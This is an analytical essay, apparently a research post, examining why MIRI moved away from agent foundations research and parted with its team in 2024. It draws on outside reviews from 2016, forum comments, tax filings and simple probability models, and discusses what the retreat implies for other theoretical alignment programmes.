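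Another commenter on MIRI's update thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. Conceptual progress is often invisible to outsiders until it suddenly arrives, as it was with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and the problem looked hopeless only until they gave up that idea. The commenter estimated that just 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter worried that MIRI had judged the problem too hard when the fault lay in those assumptions.

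One half of this objection is stronger than the other. The model above already allows for sudden progress, and that possibility doesn't make success likely by any particular date. Einstein's success also came after those decades of failure, much as the ReLU followed decades of sigmoids.

The small number of independent attempts is more important. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of 20 approaches has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. If they are truly independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within nine years is

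$$1 - 0.99^{20 \times 9} \approx 84\%.$$

If all 20 rest on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, the chance is only about 9%. MIRI's experience is mostly evidence about this second situation. A funder who accepted this argument would have a reason to support people with new assumptions, but not necessarily to continue MIRI's own agenda.

### MIRI's position since then

MIRI has not returned to a research-first strategy. In December 2024, a member of its communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In April 2025, MIRI said that trends in AI increasingly pointed to disaster, and again gave this as the background to its change of strategy.

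MIRI's official position still leaves room for technical work if policy buys it more time, but Yudkowsky's own view leaves less. He has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", and contrasted it with backing off to solve the problem with a clever theory. Vanessa Kosoy asked how the augmented people would then align AI, and another reader summarised his answer as being that they would have to work that out themselves. So a halt alone would not persuade him to return to agent foundations, and he doesn't seem to expect theory written today to be much help to the people who come later.

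## Why did MIRI part with its Agent Foundations team in 2024?

By mid-2024 MIRI was campaigning for a halt that could give slow research several more decades, including the agent foundations work MIRI had started. Leaders worried only about time would have had a reason to continue that work in case the campaign succeeded, but MIRI parted with the team. This decision helps more than any other in the retreat to distinguish between failed agendas and pessimism about time as explanations.

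### The announcement

MIRI gave its reasons in its June newsletter. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and they turned to other priorities. MIRI thanked the researchers for "some stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges.

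MIRI's senior leaders had considered keeping the team but changing what it worked on, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. Under the second option, MIRI would have handled the team's legal and financial affairs, while the team would have otherwise run itself and spent only what donors gave for it. AI Impacts, the group that collected the data on mathematical conjectures, had a similar arrangement. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but it didn't explain what was wrong with the alternatives.

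The second option would have cost MIRI little, since the team's own donors would have paid the salaries. MIRI was not short of money either. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it had spent less that year than planned. MIRI worried that the donors who had paid for its alignment research might not pay for a policy campaign, but if anything that was a reason to keep a research team those donors liked.

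The decision seems to have taken months. In MIRI's January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI was still supporting "various technical research programs". Neither of them promised to keep the Agent Foundations team. Demski recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that much of his research time in the first half of the year went on the decision process, and later on grant applications and job hunting. MIRI's leaders were therefore probably discussing the team's future by the time Stewart wrote, or soon afterwards.

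The process was so slow that one impressive new AI model probably didn't prompt the decision. MIRI's forecasts don't seem to have changed suddenly either. In a comment on MIRI's record of predictions, Bensinger recalled that in 2016 and 2017 various people there had moved to median forecasts of 2030 to 2040 for advanced AI, and that their forecasts "haven't jumped around a ton since then".

MIRI's leaders had been lukewarm about the team for some time. After the 2017 programme failed, MIRI judged research by two standards. An idea with significant hope would become the focus of the whole organisation, while one with even a little hope deserved funding from someone, at MIRI or elsewhere. MIRI's decision in 2021 and 2022 to keep the team without expanding it suggests that agent foundations met only the lower standard. By 2024, MIRI's leaders no longer wanted to house the team even if others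 paid for it.

### Why not keep research that a halt would help?

In a comment on MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong, a reader asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host research on problems that someone has to solve eventually. The reader accepted that agent foundations didn't suit an organisation that mostly campaigned for a pause, but argued that the benefit of a pause is the extra time it gives people to work on something. Even if the plan was to pause AI and let genetically enhanced people work out alignment, the reader added, MIRI should want to give them as much useful earlier work as possible.

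Another commenter saw little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year. They thought the goal was to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights.

Both factors matter, but it doesn't follow that MIRI should have split its effort between them. Let $q$ be the probability of an adequate halt and $s$ the probability that people use the halt well enough to avoid catastrophe afterwards. If catastrophe is nearly certain without a halt, as MIRI believes, the chance of a good outcome is about $q \times s$. Suppose $q$ is 5% and $s$ is 40%, which gives 2%. Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to this chance, while raising $s$ by one point adds only 0.05. An organisation with these beliefs could spend all its own money on policy and still think theory was valuable.

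MIRI's priorities are understandable, but they don't explain why it turned down an arrangement in which other people would have paid for the theoretical work. Pessimism about time doesn't require turning it down. Gillen, who now works with several former members of the team at Resolution, thinks their research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He ranks delaying superintelligence above this research, but he continues the research.

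### Hope in agent foundations "in particular"

Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied to the reader who had raised the puzzle. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. He said its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, but he considered such research net-positive.

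He also divided possible projects into four groups, according to whether they were alignment work and whether they had high expected value with a halt or without one. MIRI's main aims were to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation in case somebody had a better idea. But it was "pretty open" to promising projects in all four groups if they suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen anywhere else.

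This is the best evidence that MIRI's leaders doubted the agenda itself, and not only whether there was time to complete it. If they had thought agent foundations needed only more time, they would have counted it among the alignment projects with high value under a halt, a group that Bensinger said was open. The words "in particular" also suggest that they rated it below some other alignment research.

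However, Bensinger didn't explain why hope was low. Someone could think the mathematics was excellent and still have little hope in it, if they expected no halt to AI development and too little time without one. He was also describing his own model of MIRI, and he wasn't one of the team's two sponsors. His reply and the newsletter are compatible, since a leader could think both that agent foundations was slow and that other research was more promising.

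It would help to know which alignment projects did seem promising. Another commenter asked Bensinger what sort of work might plausibly go in the two alignment groups. The commenter also asked whether "high" value meant good enough that anyone should do the work, or whether MIRI was setting an especially high bar because alignment research no longer seemed the most important thing. Neither question got an answer in the thread. If MIRI's leaders couldn't name an example, their doubts were probably about alignment research in general, and "in particular" means less than it seems to.

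MIRI kept at least one theorist. Max Harms has been a researcher there since 2017, according to his MIRI staff profile, *Max Harms*. He works mainly on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to stay under the control of its human operators, which he thinks should be the central goal of AI design. This is close to the shutdown problem, which Yudkowsky counted among MIRI's failures, so an earlier failure had not stopped MIRI from employing someone to work on a problem. Harms hopes his approach could work even with present-day training methods, while agent foundations was never about systems trained that way. This difference may be why MIRI kept supporting his work but not agent foundations, though he is only one researcher and his agenda is his own, not MIRI's.

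In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes taking up alignment theory full time after leaving MIRI on good terms. She managed MIRI's communications team in 2024 and set out MIRI's case for shutting down frontier AI. She now studies natural abstractions, the idea that different minds learning about the same world will arrive at similar concepts. Her subject is close to Eisenstat's theory of condensation. She doesn't want to stop AI research forever, so she thinks "we're going to need a technical alignment solution". At least one person at the centre of MIRI's campaign evidently saw no conflict between calling for a halt and working on alignment theory.

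### Could the theory wait?

One way to value theory under a halt and still let the team go is to restart the research once the halt begins. A reader of MIRI's January update discussed this option for mind uploading. The reader argued that if a pause might be limited or fragile, people should build up the field now so that researchers would be ready to make the most of it. If the pause were going to last indefinitely, they could build the field from scratch after it began.

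The same argument applies to agent foundations. Suppose a halt begins in five years and the research has a 5% chance of maturing in each year that people work on it. If the halt lasts five years, starting now instead of when the halt begins raises the chance of a mature theory from 23% to 40%. If it lasts 30 years, the chance rises from 79% to 83%. If it lasts a century, the theory almost certainly matures either way.

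MIRI wanted a long halt to frontier AI development. Stewart described an agreement that would slow frontier AI "for a very long time", and Bensinger wrote that good laws and some luck might delay it by "quite a few decades". To people hoping for a delay that long, a five-year interruption in research would matter little, so letting the team go is weaker evidence that MIRI doubted the mathematics than it first appears.

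But the calculation assumes that a new team could be fully productive from the start. Agent foundations has few practitioners, and some of them might have found other careers by then. Many of the field's ideas exist only in their heads or in informal notes. Even a gain of four percentage points would have been worthwhile at almost no cost to MIRI. The calculation could explain why MIRI's leaders felt no urgency about the team, but not why they refused to host it.

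An outside supporter of the team made a different case for keeping it, arguing in an unpublished open letter to MIRI that agent foundations might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI systems could speed up alignment research. Bensinger doubted that such a period would be much use. He thought that an AI both safe enough to trust and capable enough to help greatly with alignment was a narrow target, if one existed at all, and that people would have trouble checking its answers. If MIRI's leaders agreed with him, they had less reason to keep a team ready.

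### Did the team still belong at MIRI?

Soares and Yudkowsky's belief that unaided humans shouldn't attempt alignment may explain the decision more simply. During a halt, they would want smarter people to do the work, and they might expect those people to recreate a decade of agent foundations quickly or do without it. This explanation fits the two sponsors well but not MIRI as a whole, which went on supporting other unaided humans. Bensinger also thought humanity should plausibly work on alignment in parallel with enhancement during a pause.

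The employee who later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" also wrote that different people within MIRI champion different projects, and that a project has little chance without an owner who has a clear and ambitious vision for it. The sponsors' opinion may therefore have mattered more than the majority's. Once Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope, the team no longer had its original champions. The employee thought the researchers had produced a lot of good work, and that many of their ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The phrase "at the time" is compatible with the view that the team had been an excellent investment in 2015 but no longer was in 2024.

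Some supporters of the research welcomed the split. One commenter on the newsletter pointed out that advocacy and agent foundations are very different work. MIRI could now take more controversial positions without affecting the researchers, who might find it easier to get money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. The same concerns are a plausible reason to reject fiscal sponsorship, because a sponsored group would still have depended on MIRI legally and shared some of its reputation.

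The supporter who wrote the open letter also came to accept the separation, which had at first seemed "a really bad move". After talking with the researchers, the supporter decided that they would be healthier in an institution devoted to agent foundations, where they could raise money, manage themselves and choose their own agendas. At MIRI, in the supporter's view, they were "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". The supporter still considered this kind of research one of the most likely sources of the progress humanity needs. By then the supporter had spent a few weeks helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor and plan an organisation, though the researchers had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda.

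Independence was hard at first. In August 2024 Demski still had no grant and was asking readers for monthly donations. One reader calculated that to earn a salary he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest donation level, which another reader put at $50. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants, of $37,000 and $166,000, for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. Together they would pay perhaps one or two researchers for a year.

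Demski planned to continue much the same research, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that this seemed better than switching to something else. Even if they simply thought he was best suited to it, they would hardly have given that advice if they believed the research was worthless. So the decision to part with the team probably reflects the judgement of a few leaders more than a consensus at MIRI.

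The decision counts against the idea that MIRI's leaders were worried only about time. They kept other alignment research, and they turned down a cheap way to keep this team going in case a halt came. A poor fit with the new MIRI may explain why they preferred a complete separation to fiscal sponsorship, but the fit was poor largely because the sponsors had already lost hope. None of the evidence shows that they thought the theorems were bad or the original bet foolish. They probably came to see agent foundations as too slow to matter without a halt and not promising enough to preserve for one.

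## What do outside reviewers and former staff say went wrong?

Outside experts formed a low opinion of MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016, one of the agenda's two best years by MIRI's own scoring. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the agenda over several years, and anyone who explains the retreat now knows how it ended, but hindsight can't have influenced the experts' judgement in 2016.

### The 2016 review

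In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found its work especially difficult to evaluate. MIRI picked out five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. One was logical induction, which it had not yet published. Two earlier papers each solved part of the same problem. One was about assigning probabilities that respect the logical relationships between claims, and the other was about learning from regularities in past answers. The fourth result was a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, also on logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that reasons about its own proofs.

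Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read the four papers, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

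Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with an enormous effect on society) within 20 years.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the comparison with a student was unfair to MIRI. He wrote that he would be ecstatic if a bright student, told to work on AI safety and then left alone, produced something like MIRI's results. But those results came from several people at an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015.

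The sample was also narrow. It favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, and included no decision theory. MIRI had asked for secrecy about logical induction, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. The review is therefore weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's best mathematics, but better evidence about whether this kind of research would help, since the advisers discussed that question at length.

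Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL, a formal logic whose proofs software can check, to build a chain of programs in which each program checks proofs about the next. The chain can be as long as the user chooses, provided the user assumes that large enough infinite sets exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, though nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

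The two advisers who read the paper still doubted that it mattered. One expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic only when it was useful, and felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The other thought developers would probably train systems to reason well, so that their reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question". That fairly describes today's language models. In this case the reviewers doubted that the problem would ever come up, but they did not criticize the researchers' ability.

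### What MIRI predicted

MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than time allowed, whether or not the research had made progress. Soares (2016) published his forecasts for the outside reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The last column gives the overall reaction that Open Philanthropy reported.

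| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Patterns | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressed |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

Soares was right about most of the papers but wrong about the last, which he had expected few people to understand. He would have preferred a different selection of results. MIRI had also offered its work on reflective oracles, which he gave at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, but Open Philanthropy left it out.

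These forecasts limit how much anyone can learn from the reviews. Soares believed MIRI was making progress and still gave the coherence paper an 80% chance of a reception below "good". Even if such a reception had been certain without any progress, a person who began at 50% and trusted his forecast should only have lowered their probability of progress to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+1} \approx 44\%.$$

He thought the coherence and patterns papers were interesting mainly as a pair. The simple way to respect logic and the simple way to learn patterns turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine the advantages of both led to logical induction. A reviewer who saw only one paper would miss this.

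Yudkowsky went further, writing before the review that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". When MIRI's solutions looked difficult, he took that as a sign that the researchers were "flailing around". On this view, reviewers who looked for difficult mathematics were using the wrong test. But if outsiders couldn't recognise progress and difficulty didn't indicate it, MIRI had little except its own judgement for assessing its work.

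The predictions also don't resolve the doubts about relevance. Soares said he mostly agreed with the advisers about what developers would do by default, and he didn't expect developers to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He disagreed with the advisers on two other points. He thought such systems would be harder to align without that understanding, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first. The first point is still in dispute, but events have so far supported the advisers' view on the second, because developers kept using deep learning.

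### A small grant, then a larger one

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead. It had "strong reservations" about the research, but made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when few others had. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

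In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. No comparable researcher had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

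On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it now thought there was a robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A grantmaker can reasonably pay for a small chance of something extremely valuable. The new review shows that the 2016 sample had made MIRI's mathematics look weaker than it was, but not that the advisers were wrong about deep learning. The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could spend it on the 2017 programme, which these reviewers had not assessed.

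### Dewey's estimate

Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, gave his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed with MIRI that mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be catastrophic, that people might be unable to intervene after a certain point, and that theories like AIXI were unsatisfactory for most of the reasons MIRI gave. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would fix these problems.

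He thought there was about a 25% chance that its descriptions would apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that even AIXI, the best-known example, had served at most as inspiration. An approximation that a real computer could run might also lose the properties that made the ideal theory attractive.

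Dewey's second reason for doubt was that few AI researchers championed the work. He thought this was only partly because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, since academics had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility. He acknowledged that few professional philosophers championed MIRI's decision theory either, though he was fairly sure it was a significant step forward in philosophy. In that case, he blamed social dynamics and poor communication.

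Together, these doubts left him about 20% confident that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He was also about 75% confident that something else would prove more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. A system that reasoned only in steps people endorsed would be unlikely to reach a very harmful decision. Allowing for this other research lowered his estimate to about 10%.

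The figures aren't meant to multiply exactly, since 20% of the remaining 25% is only 5%. Dewey respected MIRI's researchers and said their optimism raised the lowest credence he would give.

His 10% also assumes that the theory has already matured, so it covers only the second and third factors in the model above. For a programme with a 5% yearly chance of maturing and nine years left, the chance that it matures and helps is about

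$$0.37 \times 0.10 \approx 4\%.$$

With 30 years it is about 8%. The actual gain from extra time might be larger, because Dewey thought the theory was more likely to apply if advanced AI came later and looked less like current systems. A short timeline therefore leaves less time to finish the theory and also makes it less likely to apply.

Dewey didn't want MIRI to stop. He was keen to support some of this work because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the approach was better than it looked. One reader went further, writing that if the work had a 10% chance of being instrumental in averting an existential catastrophe, as many people as possible should be doing it.

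### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary of why MIRI did this research, but rejected the idea that even minor flaws would probably cause a catastrophe. He expected any large piece of software to have trivial flaws, and he didn't think AGI needed a proof of safety before anyone ran it. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system didn't work, or that its developers could see it was misaligned and couldn't fix it.

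Soares worried that a small early choice would be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed minor, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares thought the choice of how an AI directs its own thinking could be similar, because developers would struggle to correct it late in a project.

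He also didn't expect each theorem to prevent a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world must cope with facts it hasn't had time to work out. He agreed that AIXI had had little influence, and thought this was partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He considered the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents.

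Those precedents show that basic theory can be useful in AI, but not that MIRI's theory would be. Dewey had said that an attempt to apply such descriptions to real systems was the thing most likely to raise his estimate, and in the discussion he suggested AlphaGo as a test case. The program has to guess the result of a search that is too long to carry out, which is a form of logical uncertainty. Explaining how such a program might fail would have been a fair test of MIRI's theory. Soares's reply offered no such example.

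Other readers questioned whether Dewey had compared the alternatives fairly. One argued that Christiano's approach, which had influenced Dewey, might look more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that most of their problems would arise for MIRI too.

Another reader pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured using it for alignment. Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have sought similarly sceptical advisers before it made a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. The objection is fair and makes the advisers' agreement less impressive. However, Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before he moved towards machine learning, so at least one adviser knew MIRI's approach well.

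### What insiders blame

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI funded, thinks MIRI made important progress in agent foundations but missed an opportunity to make much more. In a forum comment, she described it as something of an echo chamber, too attached to its founders' ideas and poorly organised. She also thought hubris had kept it from engaging with earlier research. When asked what it had neglected, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

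Kosoy still considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment. She worries that many people took MIRI's admission of defeat as proof that no such approach could work. She has a stake in the question, since her own programme is built on learning theory and she hopes others will join it. She mostly kept quiet while MIRI was paying her, though she said it never pressured her to.

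The 2016 reviews support part of her complaint. An outside reviewer of the patterns paper said the researchers should have used an existing framework for learning from delayed answers. The reviewer also asked why they hadn't tried the simplest standard method, which keeps a set of forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done well. Soares conceded the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield".

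But he had an answer about the method. In one of the paper's examples, long runs of outcomes all depend on one toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads and determines 20 outcomes, a method that counts these as 20 separate successes will multiply the weight of a forecaster that always predicts heads, relative to one that says 50%, by $2^{20}$, or about a million. A single toss justifies a factor of only two. MIRI's method was designed to avoid this mistake, which the standard method makes. The researchers knew the existing field less well than they should have, but in this case it didn't already contain what they needed.

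In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski criticizes the secrecy of MIRI's research. He writes that secret research missed out on the feedback that public work gets, and also left him unsure how success would change anything. People at MIRI had the idea that if they found something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. In the model above, this lowers the chance that a finished theory changes the outcome. Demski accepts that some dangerous work should stay secret, but he came away from secret research feeling somewhat burned out.

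This criticism fits the 2017 programme better than it fits the agent foundations work, most of which MIRI published. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had already complained that MIRI had too little contact with academia and very little practical experience with machine learning. Two years later MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, which made contact with outsiders even harder.

Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and it was quite different from what Soares thought he had explained. Soares said this miscommunication was completely his fault and that he should have asked Dewey to repeat the ideas back much earlier.

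### A sound subject, badly pursued

Bad execution was listed earlier as one kind of disappointment, but these accounts make it important enough to count as a third explanation. The usual failed-agenda explanation gives funders a reason to avoid the subject, and the pessimism explanation gives them a reason to avoid slow work. But if MIRI pursued a good subject badly, funders should look for a group that would do it better.

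Kosoy and Demski have both continued working on agent foundations, as people who believed this idea would. The advisers' comparison with a student also gives the idea some support, because they thought supervision would have made such a student substantially more productive. This suggests better guidance could have sped up the same research.

Slow progress was only part of the problem. If better management had doubled a programme's yearly chance of maturing from 5% to 10%, its chance of maturing within nine years would have risen from 37% to 61%. With Dewey's 10% chance of usefulness, the overall chance would have risen only from about 4% to 6%. Raising the chance of usefulness to 50% at the original speed would have brought the overall chance to about 18%.

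Kosoy could reply that better execution would have improved both. Developers build systems that learn from data, and learning theory is the mathematics of such systems. If MIRI had started with learning theory, its work might have been more relevant to them. This is plausible, but it would also have been hard to find a theory of learning that explained modern neural networks well enough to align them.

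At least one insider doubts that agent foundations was sound as a safety project. An early contributor, whom the paper on cooperation between programs credits with its main result, wrote in 2026 that the field has little connection to the AI systems developers are building now. The contributor loves the work as mathematics and philosophy but is wary of overselling it. This criticism is close to what the advisers said ten years earlier, and it comes from someone with good reason to value the results.

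### Did MIRI run out of money?

A lack of money is an obvious possible reason for an organisation to cut its research, though none of the critics mentions it. Readers can check this against the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows year-end net assets divided by that year's spending.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets | Years of spending in reserve |
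|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

A shortage of money could most plausibly have affected the research in 2020, when MIRI wrote off its 2017 programme. It had little more than one year of reserves and aims to keep at least two. But its income had risen by about 65% in a year and slightly exceeded its spending. In 2021 it received $25.6 million, more than three times its 2020 income, so it could have restarted the research if a shortage had stopped it. Instead, it cut its spending, to $5.3 million in 2022.

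MIRI's income fell sharply after 2021, at least partly because it had already retreated from research. It had held no fundraiser since 2019, and it explained that earlier donations and its reduced research ambitions had made one unnecessary. At the end of 2023, the year it put policy first, MIRI also had nearly three years of spending in reserve, which makes the fall in income a weaker explanation for the change of priorities.

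MIRI could have afforded the Agent Foundations team too. The research fellows listed in its filing for 2023 earned between about $180,000 and $240,000. Even five people at the top of that range would have cost about $1.2 million a year before benefits, or 6% of MIRI's net assets. MIRI chose to spend its money on other things. Its *Form 990* (2025), the tax filing for 2024, describes the research team's work as serving "AI governance goals" and lists three publications about evaluating AI systems and verifying international agreements.

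The new strategy didn't bring in more money at first. Donations fell from $1.2 million in 2023 to $0.6 million in 2024, when MIRI earned slightly more from its investments than it received from donors. MIRI had foreseen that risk when it adopted the strategy.

A lack of money may have held back MIRI's mathematical research earlier. In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant that would have paid for several more researchers. But in 2017 MIRI took in $5.9 million and spent only $2.1 million, so it could have afforded to expand the work by the time it moved its main effort away from agent foundations.

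## What does each explanation imply for other theory programmes?

People now cite MIRI's retreat in arguments about research that MIRI never did. In one forum exchange, a writer pointed out that MIRI had plenty of money saved and had been the first organisation to fund AI safety research, yet had stopped funding it because the work could not produce results quickly enough. The writer thought that any discussion of other neglected approaches should take some account of a judgement by people with so much experience.

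Another participant agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but saw no reason to judge all agent foundations work the same way. The participant was hopeful about several lines of theory, including natural abstractions and singular learning theory, and thought that only natural abstractions had ever got Soares and Yudkowsky's attention. The participant also advised the writer to argue for the conclusion directly instead of citing an organisation.

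The writer overstated the facts, since MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research going. MIRI's experience is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Its leaders knew their own research in detail, so their loss of hope in it is good evidence about that research. They are only a few of the many people forecasting when superintelligence will arrive, and a funder who already expects it within nine years learns little from hearing that MIRI agrees. Their silence on a theory they never examined is almost no evidence about whether that theory is sound.

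Even an explicit rejection might not mean much, because Yudkowsky's standard for new research was so high. Suppose a funder gives an unfamiliar programme a 10% chance of being useful, and MIRI's leaders then decline to back it. If they would decline every useless programme and 95% of the useful ones, the funder's estimate should fall only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

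A judge who turns nearly everything down gives little information about any particular proposal.

### If time was the problem

Pessimism about time applies to every slow programme, regardless of its mathematics. Gillen applies it beyond theory too. He expects most AI safety work, including his own, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon. But people who share this forecast still disagree about what to do.

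Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two to three years. He also thinks now is the right time to slow AI development. He is therefore close to MIRI on timing and policy, yet in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that is betting heavily on theory.

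Irving's main reason is that AI companies get their evidence from systems that are not yet superintelligent. He expects behaviour to change as AI passes human level, and he doesn't trust good behaviour to carry over. A mathematical model can describe a system that nobody can test yet.

His example is debate, a proposed training method where two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a flaw neither side could find. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says a theoretical model of this failure is easy to write down, but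 nobody has a good solution.

A result like this can be useful long before anyone has a complete theory, because it gives developers a warning about a method they may be planning to use. Research can therefore mature in time without being finished. Under the model above, a programme that needs a finished theory of agency achieves nothing if it misses the deadline, while one that produces warnings along the way may already have done much of its good.

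Short timelines have also led a major funder to spend more on theory. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to its technical AI safety, security and field-building work, up from $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that grantmaking gives the prospect of transformative AI within a few years as a reason for larger and faster grants. One was an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

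A funder with a billion dollars to spend can back many projects with small chances of success, but MIRI couldn't. MIRI may therefore have been right to choose policy, but the comparison does show that a forecast of early superintelligence is not enough to rule out theoretical research.

Another kind of pessimism, that developers would not use the answer, may be harder for other programmes to escape. In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledged that several nonprofits were working on alignment theory and that none had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale, so MIRI was not unusual in this respect.

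### If the agenda was at fault

If an agenda failed, that is a reason to doubt other programmes that share the causes of its failure. Three programmes that people often mention alongside MIRI's work share those causes to different degrees.

**Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda** is the closest relative. MIRI paid for some of it, and Gillen counts infra-Bayesianism as part of the tradition his team wants to continue. Kosoy asks one of MIRI's questions, how an agent can do well in a world too large for it to model, but she answers it with different mathematics. Learning theory judges an agent by its regret, the reward it loses because it didn't know its environment from the start. If the best policy would earn $V^*(T)$ over $T$ steps and the agent earns $V(T)$ on average, its regret is

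$$R(T) = V^*(T) - V(T).$$

The agent learns successfully if $R(T)/T$ approaches zero. For example, if $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

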